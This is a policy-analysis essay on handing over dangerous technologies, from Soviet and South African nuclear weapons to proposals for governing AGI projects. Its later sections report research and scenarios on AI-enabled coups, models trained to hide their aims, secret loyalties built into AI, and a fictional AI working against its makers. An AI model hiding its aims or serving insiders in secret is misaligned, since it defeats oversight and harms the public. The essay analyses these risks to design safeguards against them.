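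Low stakes probably explain why the parties could agree at all. NTIA had no discretion over individual changes to the root zone, so it gave up little day-to-day power. Satellites mattered more, but the Intelsat treaty exempted systems built solely for national security, and armed forces ran their own. Members' interests clashed most sharply over rival satellite systems, and there the negotiators could agree only on non-binding recommendations. The details of planning then affected how smoothly each handover went. We can't clearly separate the effects of low stakes and planning from only two successes, and people remember these handovers as models partly because they were completed.

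Forethought's study of Intelsat acknowledges that the United States may be less willing to give up later influence in exchange for early influence in a project like MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI" if it expects its lead in AI to grow. In 1964, everyone expected the American lead in satellites to shrink. America's partners would also have less lasting leverage. Their place in the chip industry gives them more bargaining power at the start than they had over satellites, but the study notes that this could change once the United States owns enough chips to develop AGI. Intelsat, by contrast, needed its members' ground stations for as long as it carried their calls.

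## What happens to a dangerous technology when the state that owns it changes hands?

Intelsat and ICANN had years to prepare for their handovers. But the Soviet Union broke up within about four months of a failed coup in August 1991, leaving some 29,000 nuclear weapons in four new countries. Russia collected them over the next five years. South Africa, which was approaching a change of regime at about the same time, had six nuclear bombs, and its government destroyed them before it gave up power.

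### Where the weapons lay

More than two thirds of the Soviet nuclear weapons were in Russia, according to *Non-Proliferation and State Succession* (Budjeryn, 2022). Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus had almost all the rest. Strategic weapons were carried on long-range missiles and bombers that could reach the United States. Tactical weapons, meant for the battlefield, worried American officials more because they were smaller and more widely scattered. The table compares Budjeryn's counts with those in the Arms Control Association's *The Lisbon Protocol At a Glance*.

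| | Ukraine | Kazakhstan | Belarus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic warheads (Budjeryn) | about 1,840 | 1,410 | 81 |
| Strategic warheads (Arms Control Association) | 1,900 | 1,410 | 100 |
| Tactical weapons (Budjeryn) | about 2,600 | no figure | more than 100 |
| Tactical weapons (Arms Control Association) | 2,275 | uncertain | 725 |
| Parliament voted to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty | November 1994 | December 1993 | February 1993 |
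| Last warheads left | May 1996 | April 1995 | November 1996 |

The counts of strategic warheads agree fairly well. Budjeryn's total about 3,330, and a CIA list from September 1991 had 3,429, according to the National Security Archive's *3429 Soviet Nuclear Warheads Outside Russia at End of USSR in 1991* (2016). The counts of tactical warheads in Belarus differ by a factor of up to seven, so even decades later, outsiders do not know exactly how many of the most portable weapons there were.

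### Who owned them, and who could fire them?

Russia took over the Soviet Union's treaty memberships in January 1992 by sending other governments a diplomatic note, and nobody objected to its succeeding the Soviet Union as a recognised nuclear power. Ownership of the weapons outside Russia was harder to settle. Ukraine's parliament had claimed all Soviet property on Ukrainian soil, and in December 1992 the country's foreign ministry told Western embassies that Ukraine owned the components of the warheads but had deliberately not tried to gain control of the warheads themselves. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which Ukraine had promised to join, recognises only five nuclear-armed states and forbids other members to acquire control of nuclear weapons, so Ukraine was claiming as much as it could without breaking the treaty.

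Kazakhstan argued that it was a "temporary" nuclear state because the Soviet Union had tested its first bomb there in 1949. James Baker, the American secretary of state, replied that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had no such category.

Ukraine had missiles on its territory but could not fire them. Launch authority stayed in Moscow with President Boris Yeltsin and Marshal Evgenii Shaposhnikov, who commanded the joint forces of the former Soviet republics. Underground cables ran from the missile bases directly to Moscow. In April 1992 Ukrainian officials asked whether they could install a button to block a launch from their territory. The head of the Ukrainian firm that designed missile guidance systems told them this was impossible without Russia's agreement.

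Russia also had a less visible form of control through maintenance. In January 1992 Yeltsin told Baker that Russia was considering swapping a minor component during routine servicing to disable the missiles in the other three republics. A developer that still sends updates to a model running in someone else's data centre would have similar power.

### How the weapons left

In the late 1980s the Soviet army secretly began to withdraw tactical nuclear weapons from Eastern Europe, the Baltic republics, Central Asia and the Caucasus. On September 27, 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would pull back most of its own, and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev made a similar pledge a week later. The two pledges gave Moscow a political reason to continue the withdrawals even if the republics objected. In December the four republics with nuclear weapons agreed to move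 all the tactical ones to Russia by July 1, 1992.

Ukraine stopped shipping warheads to Russia in late February 1992, saying it had no proof that Russia was destroying them. The shipments resumed less than two months later, in April, after Yeltsin agreed to let Ukraine verify the destruction, and they finished on time.

Strategic weapons took four years longer to remove. In July 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union had signed START, a treaty to reduce them, but had not yet ratified it. American inspectors would need access to Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus, so the treaty couldn't work without those governments. But if they joined it as successors to the Soviet Union, they might seem to have a right to its weapons. In the Lisbon Protocol of May 23, 1992, the three states became parties to START and promised to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty as countries without nuclear weapons.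 Their presidents attached letters promising to remove every weapon within seven years. The protocol did not settle who owned the warheads in the meantime.

Belarus had suffered badly from the Chernobyl nuclear accident and was the first of the three to vote to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, without demanding anything in return. An American negotiator compared persuading it to "kicking open an open door". But it was the last to get rid of its weapons. In July 1995 a new president, Alyaksandr Lukashenka, halted the removal of the last 18 missiles because he expected Belarus and Russia to unite, and the removal resumed only after Moscow intervened. In 2023 Russia announced that it was again placing nuclear weapons in Belarus.

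Ukraine bargained hardest. Its parliament approved START in November 1993 but refused to accept the commitment to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty until Ukraine received security guarantees and compensation. In January 1994 the presidents of the United States, Russia and Ukraine agreed that Russia would supply fuel for Ukraine's nuclear power stations in return for the uranium in the warheads, and that the United States would cover the cost. A secret annex extended this to the tactical weapons that had already left Ukraine.

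Budjeryn argues that American pressure had led the new states to demand more in return for giving up their nuclear weapons. Western delegations visited the new capitals and asked about the weapons before anything else, so leaders whose economies were collapsing concluded that the weapons were their best means of holding Washington's attention.

In the Budapest Memorandum of December 5, 1994, Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's borders, not to use force against it, and to consult if a dispute arose. The English text calls these promises security "assurances", while the Russian and Ukrainian texts call them "guarantees". According to *Assurances Are Not Guarantees*, American officials had stated for the record in January 1994 that both words carried the weaker meaning of "assurances". Steven Pifer, an American diplomat who worked on the agreement, later explained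 that "we were not prepared to extend a military commitment."

Ukraine called for consultations under the memorandum in March 2014, while Russian troops were seizing Crimea. Russia annexed the peninsula anyway and invaded the rest of the country in 2022.

### Was Ukraine foolish to give them up?

After the 2022 invasion, many commentators said that Russia would not have dared to attack a nuclear-armed Ukraine, as Current (2023) reported in a review of Budjeryn's book on the subject. Budjeryn argues in the book that disarmament was right for Ukraine as well as for the world. To judge between them, it helps to separate what Ukraine possessed from what it could use:

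| What a nuclear force needs | Ukraine's position in 1992–94 |
|---|---|
| Warheads and missiles | On its territory |
| Guards | Under the Ukrainian military oath at the central warhead stores by mid-1993 |
| Authority and means to launch | In Moscow |
| Warhead maintenance | Dependent on Russia |
| Missile production | A large factory in Dnipro, which also serviced missiles in Russia |
| Enriched uranium and new warheads | No plants to make them |

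Ukraine had some reason to keep the nuclear weapons even without the launch codes. It had the guards, the factory and many skilled engineers, so with enough time it might have built its own launch system. Moscow might also have hesitated to invade if it was unsure whether Ukraine had succeeded. The sceptics were also right to doubt the promises about Ukraine's security. The political scientist John Mearsheimer warned in 1993 that Ukraine could not defend itself against Russia with conventional weapons and that no other state would protect it.

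The practical obstacles were severe, though. Vitaly Kataev, an official of the Russian military industry, wrote in September 1994 that Russian warheads had a permitted life of 12 years and that those in Ukraine were at least five to eight years old. They had at most

12 − 5 = 7 years

left, and many had four or less, so the whole force would have passed its limit by 2001. Kataev predicted that Ukraine would end up paying Russia to take the warheads away. He was working for one side of the dispute, but NTI's *Risky Business* also describes Ukraine as lacking both operational control and the nuclear fuel cycle needed for an independent programme. To keep a force beyond 2001, Ukraine would have had to build an enrichment plant and a warhead factory during hyperinflation, probably under sanctions.

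Some Ukrainian nationalists opposed keeping the nuclear weapons because they feared Russia, the same reason others now regret losing them. The diplomat Volodymyr Vasylenko argued that any nuclear force would remain tied to Russia's, so "by being a nuclear power we could not attain full independence." Volodymyr Tolubko, the only prominent general who openly wanted a deterrent, accepted that Ukraine would have to operate it jointly with Russia.

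Ukraine would also have been in danger until its own launch system worked. Russia would have known that it was about to lose its advantage, and Fearon expects a state to attack in that situation. Russia was weak in the early 1990s and might not have attacked, but Ukraine would have been taking that risk without American support.

On this evidence, Ukraine gave up physical possession of the weapons, a strong bargaining position and an expensive, risky option to build a deterrent later, rather than a working deterrent. That option looks more valuable now than it did in 1994, when the Ukrainian leadership needed Western loans immediately. Ukraine received much of the fuel and dismantling money while it still had weapons to withhold, but the promise about its borders had to last after the weapons were gone. It had reserved the right to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty if a nuclear state threatened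 its territory, but by 2014 it had no weapons left.

A country that hosted an AI data centre but lacked the keys to the models in it would be in a similar position. It could not run the models itself, but it could demand concessions by cutting the power or delaying a removal. Its bargaining power would also fade as the hardware aged, much as Ukraine's did as its warheads aged.

### Paying to keep weapons and experts in place

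Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar sponsored the main American programme to stop Soviet weapons, materials and knowledge from leaking. Congress approved it in November 1991 and President Bush signed it on December 12, before the Soviet Union formally ended. The programme offered $400 million a year from the defence budget to help the successor states secure, transport and dismantle weapons, and to move military industry into civilian work. Some of the spending was modest, such as the roughly $5,000 it paid for lunch, dinner and mementos when Ukraine destroyed a missile and its silo in October 1996.

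The United States also bought up nuclear material. In 1994 American teams secretly removed about 500 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from a plant in northern Kazakhstan. Under a separate agreement that ran until 2013, Russia diluted 500 tonnes of weapons uranium and sold it as reactor fuel for about $17 billion. Being able to sell its uranium legally gave a bankrupt government a reason to guard it.

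Three days after Bush signed the Nunn-Lugar law, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney said on television that if the Soviets kept control of 99% of 25,000 nuclear weapons, 250 could still escape their control. As far as anyone knows, none did. The National Security Archive gives much of the credit to Nunn-Lugar. The money helped with the strategic missiles, but the tactical weapons, which were the easiest to steal, had all reached Russia about six months after the law passed, before the programme had spent much. The Soviet army deserves most of the credit for moving them. In September 1991 the CIA had judged the army's controls generally adequate unless there was a major crisis such as a nationwide civil war, which never came.

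Weapons scientists were harder to keep than warheads. In July 1993 Russia's two main weapons laboratories could not pay their staff, and according to PONARS Eurasia, nuclear physicists looked for jobs driving trams. To give former weapons scientists an income, the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed in 1992 to create the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow. The centre opened in 1994 and paid them to do civilian research in their home countries, sending much of the money directly to them so their institutes could not divert it. Over two decades it supported tens of thousands of people. President Dmitry Medvedev signed a decree on Russia's withdrawal in August 2010, and the centre later moved to Kazakhstan.

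### Did the grants work?

Deborah Yarsike Ball and Theodore Gerber tested whether Western grants made Russian scientists less willing to work for hostile states. They surveyed 602 physicists, biologists and chemists at twenty institutes between November 2002 and January 2003. About a fifth said they would consider working in Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea. According to *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, the Wilson Center's summary of a lecture by Ball, the share was 12% among those who had received a Western grant and 25% among the rest. Russian grants made no such difference.

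Half of the sample had received Western grants, but the grants were not assigned at random. Scientists who won them were probably more successful and had better prospects at home, which could explain some of the gap between them and scientists without grants. The State Department's programme for the Moscow centre paid for the survey and had an interest in the result. A bigger limitation is that the atomic energy ministry refused access to its institutes. The abstract of *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (Ball and Gerber 2005) calls the respondents weapons scientists, but *Scientists in a Changed Institutional Environment* (Gerber and Ball 2008) acknowledges that the survey did not sample the military-industrial complex. The survey also measured only whether scientists said they would consider a job, which is very different from whether they would take it.

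The economist Ina Ganguli, in *Saving Soviet Science* (2011), found a better way to separate the effect of grants from the quality of the people who got them. In 1993 the financier George Soros offered $500, about a year's salary, to any basic scientist in the former Soviet Union who had published at least three papers in recognised journals since 1988. Ganguli compared scientists who just qualified, because their third most recent paper appeared in 1988, with otherwise similar scientists whose third most recent paper appeared in 1987.

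Many who qualified never applied, so passing the cutoff raised the share who got a grant by only 15 percentage points. It raised the average number of papers published from 1994 to 1997 by about 0.4. If the grants caused that whole increase, the effect per grant was

0.4 ÷ 0.15 ≈ 2.7 papers

Ganguli's full statistical model gives a smaller increase of 1.9 papers. Scientists who just missed the cutoff published 1.7 papers on average in those years, so a grant still more than doubled output. A grant also raised the chance that a scientist was still publishing between 1998 and 2002 by 40 percentage points, from a base of 50%.

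Overall, the $500 grants had no clear effect on emigration, though in Moscow they reduced it by 32 percentage points among scientists who were still publishing. A second type of grant, for research teams, seems to have helped team leaders move abroad. Ganguli suggests that it kept their work going long enough for them to find a foreign post.

This is good evidence that small payments kept people in science, but it covers only scientists close to the cutoff, who did not necessarily know anything about weapons. The 26,000 individual grants in the draft study cost about $13 million, roughly 3% of one year of Nunn-Lugar money. The grants were so effective because salaries had collapsed. AI engineers with offers from several companies would need far more than $500, and a successor might not be able to outbid those companies.

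By 2000, few Russian weapons experts had sold their secrets, although tens of thousands had left their laboratories, according to *Swords into Market Shares* (2000). Most of those who left had apparently stayed in Russia and changed careers.

### What went missing

Thieves took small amounts of nuclear material. In 1992 Leonid Smirnov, an engineer at an institute in Podolsk, near Moscow, carried home about 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium over several months. Each theft was small enough to fall within the losses the institute's accounts allowed for, and police caught him by chance. German police seized 363 grams of plutonium from a Moscow flight at Munich airport in August 1994, and Czech police found 2.7 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in a car in Prague that December. Up to 2 kilograms more disappeared from an institute in Abkhazia, a region of Georgia where war had driven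 out the staff, and is not known to have been recovered.

The uranium in these cases totals about 6 kilograms. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, uses 25 kilograms as the rough amount needed for a bomb. But these are only the thefts that somebody noticed. The Soviet system had protected its material by isolating it and watching the people who worked with it. In 1994 the American embassy in Moscow was still reporting "holes in the fence" at Russian sites. Without a complete inventory from before the collapse, nobody can rule out that more is missing.

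### South Africa destroys its own bombs

South Africa had built six bombs in secret and was working on a seventh when F. W. de Klerk became president in September 1989. Unlike Ukraine, it had designed and made its own weapons and could have used them. De Klerk was also preparing to negotiate an end to white rule. He decided to destroy the bombs, in this order:

1. On February 1, 1990, the plant that made the highly enriched uranium closed.
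2. On February 26 de Klerk ordered the dismantling in writing. Engineers took the bombs apart, melted down the uranium and returned it to the state's Atomic Energy Corporation by September 1991. A physics professor, Wynand Mouton, audited the work.
3. In July 1991 South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and IAEA inspectors arrived that November. The government did not tell them about the bombs.
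4. Officials shredded the design documents. De Klerk then revealed the programme to parliament on March 24, 1993, thirteen months before the first election open to all races.

The inspectors had to verify the destruction of bombs they had never seen. South Africa let them visit any site and interview former staff. The inspectors used the enrichment plant's daily operating records and its leftover uranium to estimate how much weapons material it could have produced, and compared that estimate with the stock. They found no evidence that any was missing. They also watched workers fill in the test shafts in the Kalahari desert.

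De Klerk told parliament that South Africa no longer needed a deterrent. Cuban troops were leaving Angola, neighbouring Namibia had become independent, and the Cold War was over. Joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty would also help end the country's isolation. Many critics suspected that his government wanted to keep the bombs from the African National Congress (ANC), which was likely to win an election and was friendly with Libya and Cuba. The written order to dismantle the bombs came fifteen days after Nelson Mandela left prison, and the ANC had no say in the decision.

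The dates fit both explanations, because the end of the Cold War removed the threat and also made a settlement with the ANC possible. The secrecy and the shredding suggest that de Klerk did not want his successors to have the choice of keeping the bomb. But a government that only wanted to disarm would also have had good reason to destroy bomb designs. Both motives probably mattered, and de Klerk never had to choose between them because both led him to disarm.

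South Africa's new government inherited the uranium. Two decades later the country still had roughly 220 kilograms and had refused American requests to give it up. The skills also survived. In 2007 and 2008 two engineers who had supplied the old enrichment programme pleaded guilty in South Africa to charges connected with equipment for Libya's secret nuclear programme.

Destroying a technology avoids the need to trust a successor, and an AI company could delete its model weights in minutes if it feared who would take over. The successor would still have the data centres and perhaps the engineers, so it might be able to train a replacement within months. Proving that the weights were gone would also be much harder than accounting for South Africa's uranium. Inspectors could check the uranium against the plant's records because nobody can copy uranium, but copying weights leaves the original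 file unchanged, so inspectors could miss a hidden copy.

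## How could a handover concentrate power?

Concentration risk is the danger that a handover leaves one person, group or state with power that nobody can check. Most handovers keep the technology intact, and the better they go, the more firmly the successor controls it. De Klerk's government in South Africa was an exception, because it destroyed its nuclear bombs before anyone else could inherit them. When the Atomic Energy Commission took over the American bomb programme in 1947, thousands of people still had to cooperate before anyone could build or use a weapon, whereas advanced AI might require the cooperation of far fewer.

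In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar point out that even dictators depend on other people, who can refuse orders, resign or leak documents. More than 200 coups succeeded worldwide between 1950 and 2010, but mature democracies rarely face even an attempt, because soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same. A leader who could replace soldiers and officials with obedient AI would no longer need to persuade people to cooperate.

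The argument concerns AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, political strategy and hacking. Some routes to a coup also require governments and armies to use such systems widely. Davidson and his co-authors think the danger exists with several developers but is much greater with one.

### One project instead of several

A government that takes charge of AI during a slowdown has good reasons to merge the developers. A single project has no domestic competitor to race against, can pool the developers' chips, and may be easier to protect from foreign spies. Belfield favours a joint project run by allied countries but accepts that it would concentrate power further, "from perhaps four projects to perhaps one".

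The merger would also remove the people best able to notice that something was wrong. Davidson and colleagues point out that if one project were far ahead, no outsider would understand its systems well enough to audit them. The project could audit itself, but its own AI would do much of the auditing and might be part of the problem. With several developers, a government could buy AI from more than one and have the systems monitor each other. Competition also gives companies a commercial reason, which a monopoly lacks, to release their best models.

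The number of developers may fall even without a merger, because training costs keep rising and the first company to automate its research could pull away from the rest. At the start of 2026, several companies were still competing for the lead, according to AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026). A merger now would therefore remove rivals close enough to check the leader.

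### Who may use the strongest systems

Today many employees of an AI company can use its newest models, and the public usually gets a restricted version some months later. Davidson and colleagues expect both groups to lose access as models become more dangerous. Once AI does most of the research, few human researchers will need the newest model. Senior executives and officials could exempt themselves from the restrictions by citing productivity or national security, and their staff would find it hard to stop them.

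How much an exclusive head start is worth depends on the pace of progress. If insiders have a model for *D* months before anyone else, and AI advances at *g* times its ordinary pace, their advantage in months of ordinary progress is

advantage = *D* × *g*

At the ordinary pace of progress, a three-month delay before models are released gives insiders a three-month advantage. If AI systems made a year's progress every week, the same delay would put everyone else about 13 years behind. A slowdown reduces the pace, so secrecy gives insiders less power, but safety rules that keep models in testing for longer increase the delay. If a slowdown halved the pace and tripled the delay, the insiders' advantage would grow by half.

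### Whom the systems obey

A leader could openly demand that AI systems obey them. In one of Davidson and colleagues' examples, an army buys robots during a crisis and has them trained to follow both the law and the president, without settling which comes first. The president is the lawful commander of the army, so the demand would sound reasonable.

An executive or official could also have AI secretly serve them while it appeared to serve the institution. In experiments, researchers have trained models to hide their aims, though in 2025 the deception was basic and easy to discover. Detection methods should improve as well, but auditors might have weaker AI than the people they were auditing, or too little access to find anything.

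A handover makes this problem harder because the successor receives a system it did not build. In 1947 Robert Bacher could inspect and count the bombs at Los Alamos, but a government that took over a model could not so easily tell whether the model still favoured its former owners. The successor's officials might then alter the model to favour themselves, so independent auditors would have reason to examine it before and after the transfer.

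No simple rule about obedience solves the problem. AI that follows every order from an elected leader could help that leader stay in office illegally. If it instead refused orders it considered illegitimate, it would be exercising political power itself, and in a constitutional crisis even the courts and the legislature might disagree about which orders are lawful.

### Could the first AGI project become a world government?

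Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) warns that a single AGI project could become the world's government in practice, even if no one planned it. Whoever first builds AGI has to decide what it should obey, and the most obvious arrangement gives the project's governing board the final say. If that AGI quickly led to superintelligence, the board might control systems able to run most of the economy, disarm other countries and stop anyone from building a rival. The board could choose to share this power, but nobody could force it to.

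The argument depends on a very fast and long-lasting burst of progress inside one project, with little help from outside suppliers. Forethought considers an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, fairly likely. It does not know how fast, lasting or concentrated one would be, but it cannot rule out the extreme case. It holds its policy conclusions weakly and does not offer them as all-things-considered recommendations. A slowdown that actually reduced the pace of progress would undercut the argument, because other countries would have time to react.

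A private company is the least likely to gain unchecked power, because its government starts with far more force and can seize the company. A government project has no authority above it, but foreign states might still restrain it by threatening war or withholding parts needed to make chips. An alliance that included the whole chip supply chain would be even harder to restrain from outside.

Forethought still prefers an alliance of democracies, because if one member became authoritarian, the others could oppose it from within. It also expects that a government would eventually take over a private AGI project anyway, hastily and without allies, which is a good reason to plan the handover early. But an alliance replaces outside checks with internal ones, so its voting rules matter a great deal.

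Forethought's case for leaving out other countries rests partly on how many people each arrangement would represent. Going from one ruler to 100 million represented people is an increase of eight orders of magnitude, or a factor of 10⁸, while going from several hundred million to all 8 billion is an increase of only about one. But by that measure, replacing a dictator with a committee of ten would achieve as much as extending representation from 800 million people to 8 billion, and few of the 7.2 billion left out would agree. Forethought's stronger argument is a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be good, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join the project.

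### A slowdown that ends with a committee

In *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, a slowdown puts a small committee in control. According to a leaked memo, the newest AI at OpenBrain, a fictional American company, may be working against its makers. The government puts its own people on a joint Oversight Committee, which votes six to four to slow down. OpenBrain returns to a safer, less capable model and loses its two-month lead over a Chinese rival.

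To protect OpenBrain, the president uses the Defense Production Act to shut down AGI development at five other American companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20% to 50%, while the share of all other American companies falls from 50% to 20%. The five companies' chief executives agree in return for concessions, including a place in the project. It is doubtful that the Act allows this, but the companies don't sue because they have agreed to it.

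The enlarged committee has between ten and twenty members, about half of them technology executives and half government officials, including the president. The whole committee must approve any change to the AI's basic rules. Members can read the records of one another's conversations with the AI, so nobody can secretly use it to plot against the rest. During the 2028 election they give both main parties equal access to the AI, partly out of principle and partly because they fear a whistleblower. When the opposition candidate argues that Congress should control the AI, the vice president replies that Congress is too slow.

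*AI 2027* leaves the ending open. If the committee is divided, some members might take their case to Congress, which could gain control and perhaps return it to the public. Or ambitious members could remove the others and keep power indefinitely. The authors think the struggle would probably be over by 2028, before most outsiders knew it had begun. Their summary calls the outcome a "committee takeover", and they stress that the scenario is a forecast, not a recommendation.

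In this scenario, the effects of the slowdown and the merger are easy to confuse. The slowdown brought the American and Chinese projects level, and the merger then concentrated power to undo that. The committee's rules mainly protected its members from each other, so everyone else was safe only while enough members disagreed. One scenario can't show how likely any of this is.

### Russia's temporary custodians

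Control can also become permanent when the return date passes and nobody reclaims it. This happened in Russia in 1995 and 1996, in a programme known as loans for shares. The government was short of money, and parliament had banned it from selling shares in oil companies. The banker Vladimir Potanin suggested that businessmen lend the government money and manage some of its shares in the meantime.

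*“Loans for Shares” Revisited* (Treisman, 2010) reports that lenders gave the Russian government about $800 million in loans secured by shares in 12 companies. The government did not repay them by September 1996, which allowed the lenders to auction the shares and keep 30% of any profit. They usually sold the shares to themselves. The auctions were rigged. For example, the local airport closed on the day lenders bid in a remote Siberian town for a 40% stake in the oil company Surgutneftegaz, and the company's own pension fund won.

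The schedule also gave the lenders a reason to want President Yeltsin re-elected. The loans came before the 1996 presidential election and the share sales after it, and many people expected the Communists to cancel the deals if they won. After Yeltsin won, the government could have repaid the loans and resold some of the shares for more. Treisman doesn't know why it didn't, but guesses that officials were too busy keeping a very sick president alive.

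Critics remember the programme as a gift of Russia's best companies to a few tycoons, the "oligarchs". Treisman agrees that it looked corrupt but finds that people exaggerate its effects. The shares made up only 8 to 10% of the value of a small stock market, and the largest discounts went to managers who had run the companies since Soviet times. His figures for five of the main stakes, at October 1995 share prices, give these totals:

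| Buyers | Market value | Price the state received | Discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tycoons (Yukos, Sibneft, Norilsk Nickel) | $682 million | $497 million | 27% |
| Soviet-era managers (LUKoil, Surgutneftegaz) | $671 million | $129 million | 81% |

A study of privatisations in ten other emerging markets found an average discount of about 34%, so the tycoons' terms were not unusual by that standard. At the prices of August and September 1996, when the government could still have reclaimed the shares, the tycoons' discount was about 41%. The figure for the managers' discount may be too high because it leaves out $227 million in overdue taxes that the buyer of the Surgutneftegaz stake had to pay. Even so, the discount on LUKoil alone was worth $342 million, compared with $185 million for the three tycoons' stakes together.

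The tycoons later ran their companies well. Oil output at the firms they had bought rose by 62% between 1999 and 2003, compared with 15% at state-owned firms. Only eight of the 87 Russians on the *Forbes* list of billionaires in 2008 had taken part in the programme.

Treisman's evidence covers prices, output and wealth, so it doesn't settle whether the deals damaged Russian democracy. But the state broke up Yukos within about a decade of selling it, so the tycoons' wealth did not protect them from a government that controlled the courts and tax inspectors. This supports Forethought's view that a company is unlikely to overpower its own government. The managers' gains also suggest that a hurried transfer favours insiders, who in an AI handover might be the executives negotiating the terms.

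### Do governments give emergency powers back?

The economist Robert Higgs argued that governments usually keep part of what they gain in a crisis. Hanke and Higgs's *Wake Up to the Law of the Ratchet* (2001) compares wars and depressions to a ratchet, a device that turns in only one direction. Coyne, Hall and Owens explain in *Ratchet effect* (2025) that a government takes on more activities, and new kinds of activity, during a crisis. Afterwards it gives up some of them but does not return to its original size.

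The economist Tyler Cowen, in a passage quoted by Econlib (2014), objected that Sweden avoided both world wars yet has one of the largest governments in the developed world relative to its economy. Statistical tests of whether crises enlarge government give mixed results. Young and Bologna's *Crises and government* (2016) covered 70 countries from 1966 to 2010 and found that economic crises generally had no statistically significant effect on the size or scope of government, though inflation and currency crises led to less regulation over ten years. A later version, *Crises and government* (2018), linked currency crises to larger government, and the increase was bigger after ten years than after five.

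Higgs complained in the Independent Institute's *Underappreciated Aspects of the Ratchet Effect* that economists had treated his idea as a theory only about spending. This matters for AI because a government could gain a veto over every large training run while spending little. But a thesis that covers every kind of government power is much harder to test than one about spending alone.

Studies of formal states of emergency are more relevant. Lührmann and Rooney (2019) studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016. *When Democracy has a Fever* found that a democracy was 59% more likely to erode under a state of emergency, and the later version, *Autocratization by Decree*, put the figure at 75%. These are relative increases, so a normal risk of 4% a year, for example, would rise to about 6.4% or 7%. The emergency may not be the cause, since a country in serious trouble is more likely both to declare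 one and to lose its democracy.

Bjørnskov and Voigt's *Returning to the Status Quo Ante?* (2024) studied 850 emergencies and found that a fair share of countries soon restored the civil liberties they had before. Recovery took longer where the constitution gave the executive more power during the emergency. Their earlier paper, *Emergencies* (2022), found that basic rights suffered more where governments could declare an emergency more easily.

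Requiring formal approval does not always keep governments from declaring emergencies unlawfully. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* identified 115 of 853 declarations as unlawful, or about 13%. Autocracies broke their constitutions more often, but unexpectedly, so did governments that needed a second chamber of parliament to approve the emergency. Bjørnskov and Voigt's *Covid and the Constitution* (2026) found that unlawful emergencies during the pandemic were more likely in democracies. Governments under strict rules may have more rules to break, though the same study also linked unlawful behaviour to permissive emergency provisions.

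An end date stops limiting emergency powers when renewal becomes routine. *Permanent Emergency* describes this in France and Israel. Israel's parliament has repeatedly renewed a state of emergency that began in 1948. France extended the emergency it declared in 2015 six times, then moved several of the powers into ordinary law. Germany's constitution instead defines four kinds of emergency, each with its own conditions. The Israel Democracy Institute found that emergency powers helped weaken institutions in all five countries it examined, but noted that many other democracies have come through emergencies intact.

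On this evidence, temporary control over AI would not automatically become permanent, but the risk would be greater if one official could declare the emergency, use broad powers and renew them easily. The SAFE AI Act's emergency halting orders would therefore need narrow conditions and a difficult renewal process. Officials who copied a model during the emergency could also keep the copy after the law expired, a problem that ordinary emergency laws do not have.

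### More concentrated than what?

Leaving control with the developers also concentrates power. Anthropic's founders, for example, already control most shareholder decisions. Davidson and colleagues think leaders of AI projects are most likely to build secret loyalties into AI, because they direct the work. Forethought adds that nobody designed or tested corporate governance for holding political power, and that a chief executive with AGI might ignore the board.

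The developers do not command armies, and for now they can check one another. The most dangerous successor would control both the only frontier project and the state's power to use force. A regulator that could block models but had no copy of the weights would gain much less power. Critics of a government project are therefore right about full nationalisation, but their argument is weaker against regulation.

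Supporters of slowing down reply that it can spread power. Axios reports that *AI 2040* treats concentrated power as one of the problems a longer timeline would reduce. A slowdown can spread power if it lets followers catch up, as Plan A intends. A limit that holds everyone to the same pace only gives legislatures more time to respond.

Several governments can also check one another, as long as they are independent. Suppose that abusing a joint project required the consent of three governments, and that each would agree one time in ten. If they decided separately, the chance that all three agreed would be

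0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

or one in a thousand. If two of them always followed the third, it would be one in ten again. An alliance whose members relied on the United States for their defence would probably fall somewhere in between.

### Safeguards inside a single project

If a government merges the developers, it can still limit what the project's leaders can do. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes that technical teams report to the leadership at regular intervals, whenever a model shows a capability on an agreed list, and each time effective compute grows by a set factor. Effective compute accounts for better training methods as well as more chips. In 2025, OpenAI's safety framework used a factor of two, Anthropic's four and Google DeepMind's six. Over a hundredfold increase, those factors would trigger six, three and two reports respectively.

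Urgent warnings would travel through a special channel modeled on an American intelligence system set up in 1959. In its first year, that system cut the time critical messages took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Staff who disagreed with a decision could object anonymously through a representative, and somebody would have to resolve the dispute instead of just recording it. A board of technical experts, with legal authority from Congress, could block the project from training a new model.

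These measures would help honest leaders learn about dangers in time. They would do less if the leaders themselves were the danger, because the reports would go to the board, chosen officials in the executive branch, and the project's own auditors and risk monitors. Davidson and colleagues would also inform representatives of all the major parties in the legislature and give courts and legislative committees a role in oversight. They would let several organisations sell access to the project's AI, so that no single supplier could cut off everyone else.

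Outside auditors would need access to the model's internals, its training data and preferably the code that produced it. Otherwise the project could pass an audit by showing only what it wanted the auditors to see. The auditors would also need a way to act on their findings, such as the right to take them to Congress.

Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal calls for planning the project's final stage from the beginning, but none of its seven safety features is an end date. Forethought wants an end date, like the one in MacAskill's treaty. France's and Israel's experience suggests that a date is not enough if a simple vote can extend it. A stronger rule would stop new training runs when the date passed unless the legislature approved a new arrangement. The people in charge would then have something to lose by delaying, though they would still have the models they had already trained.

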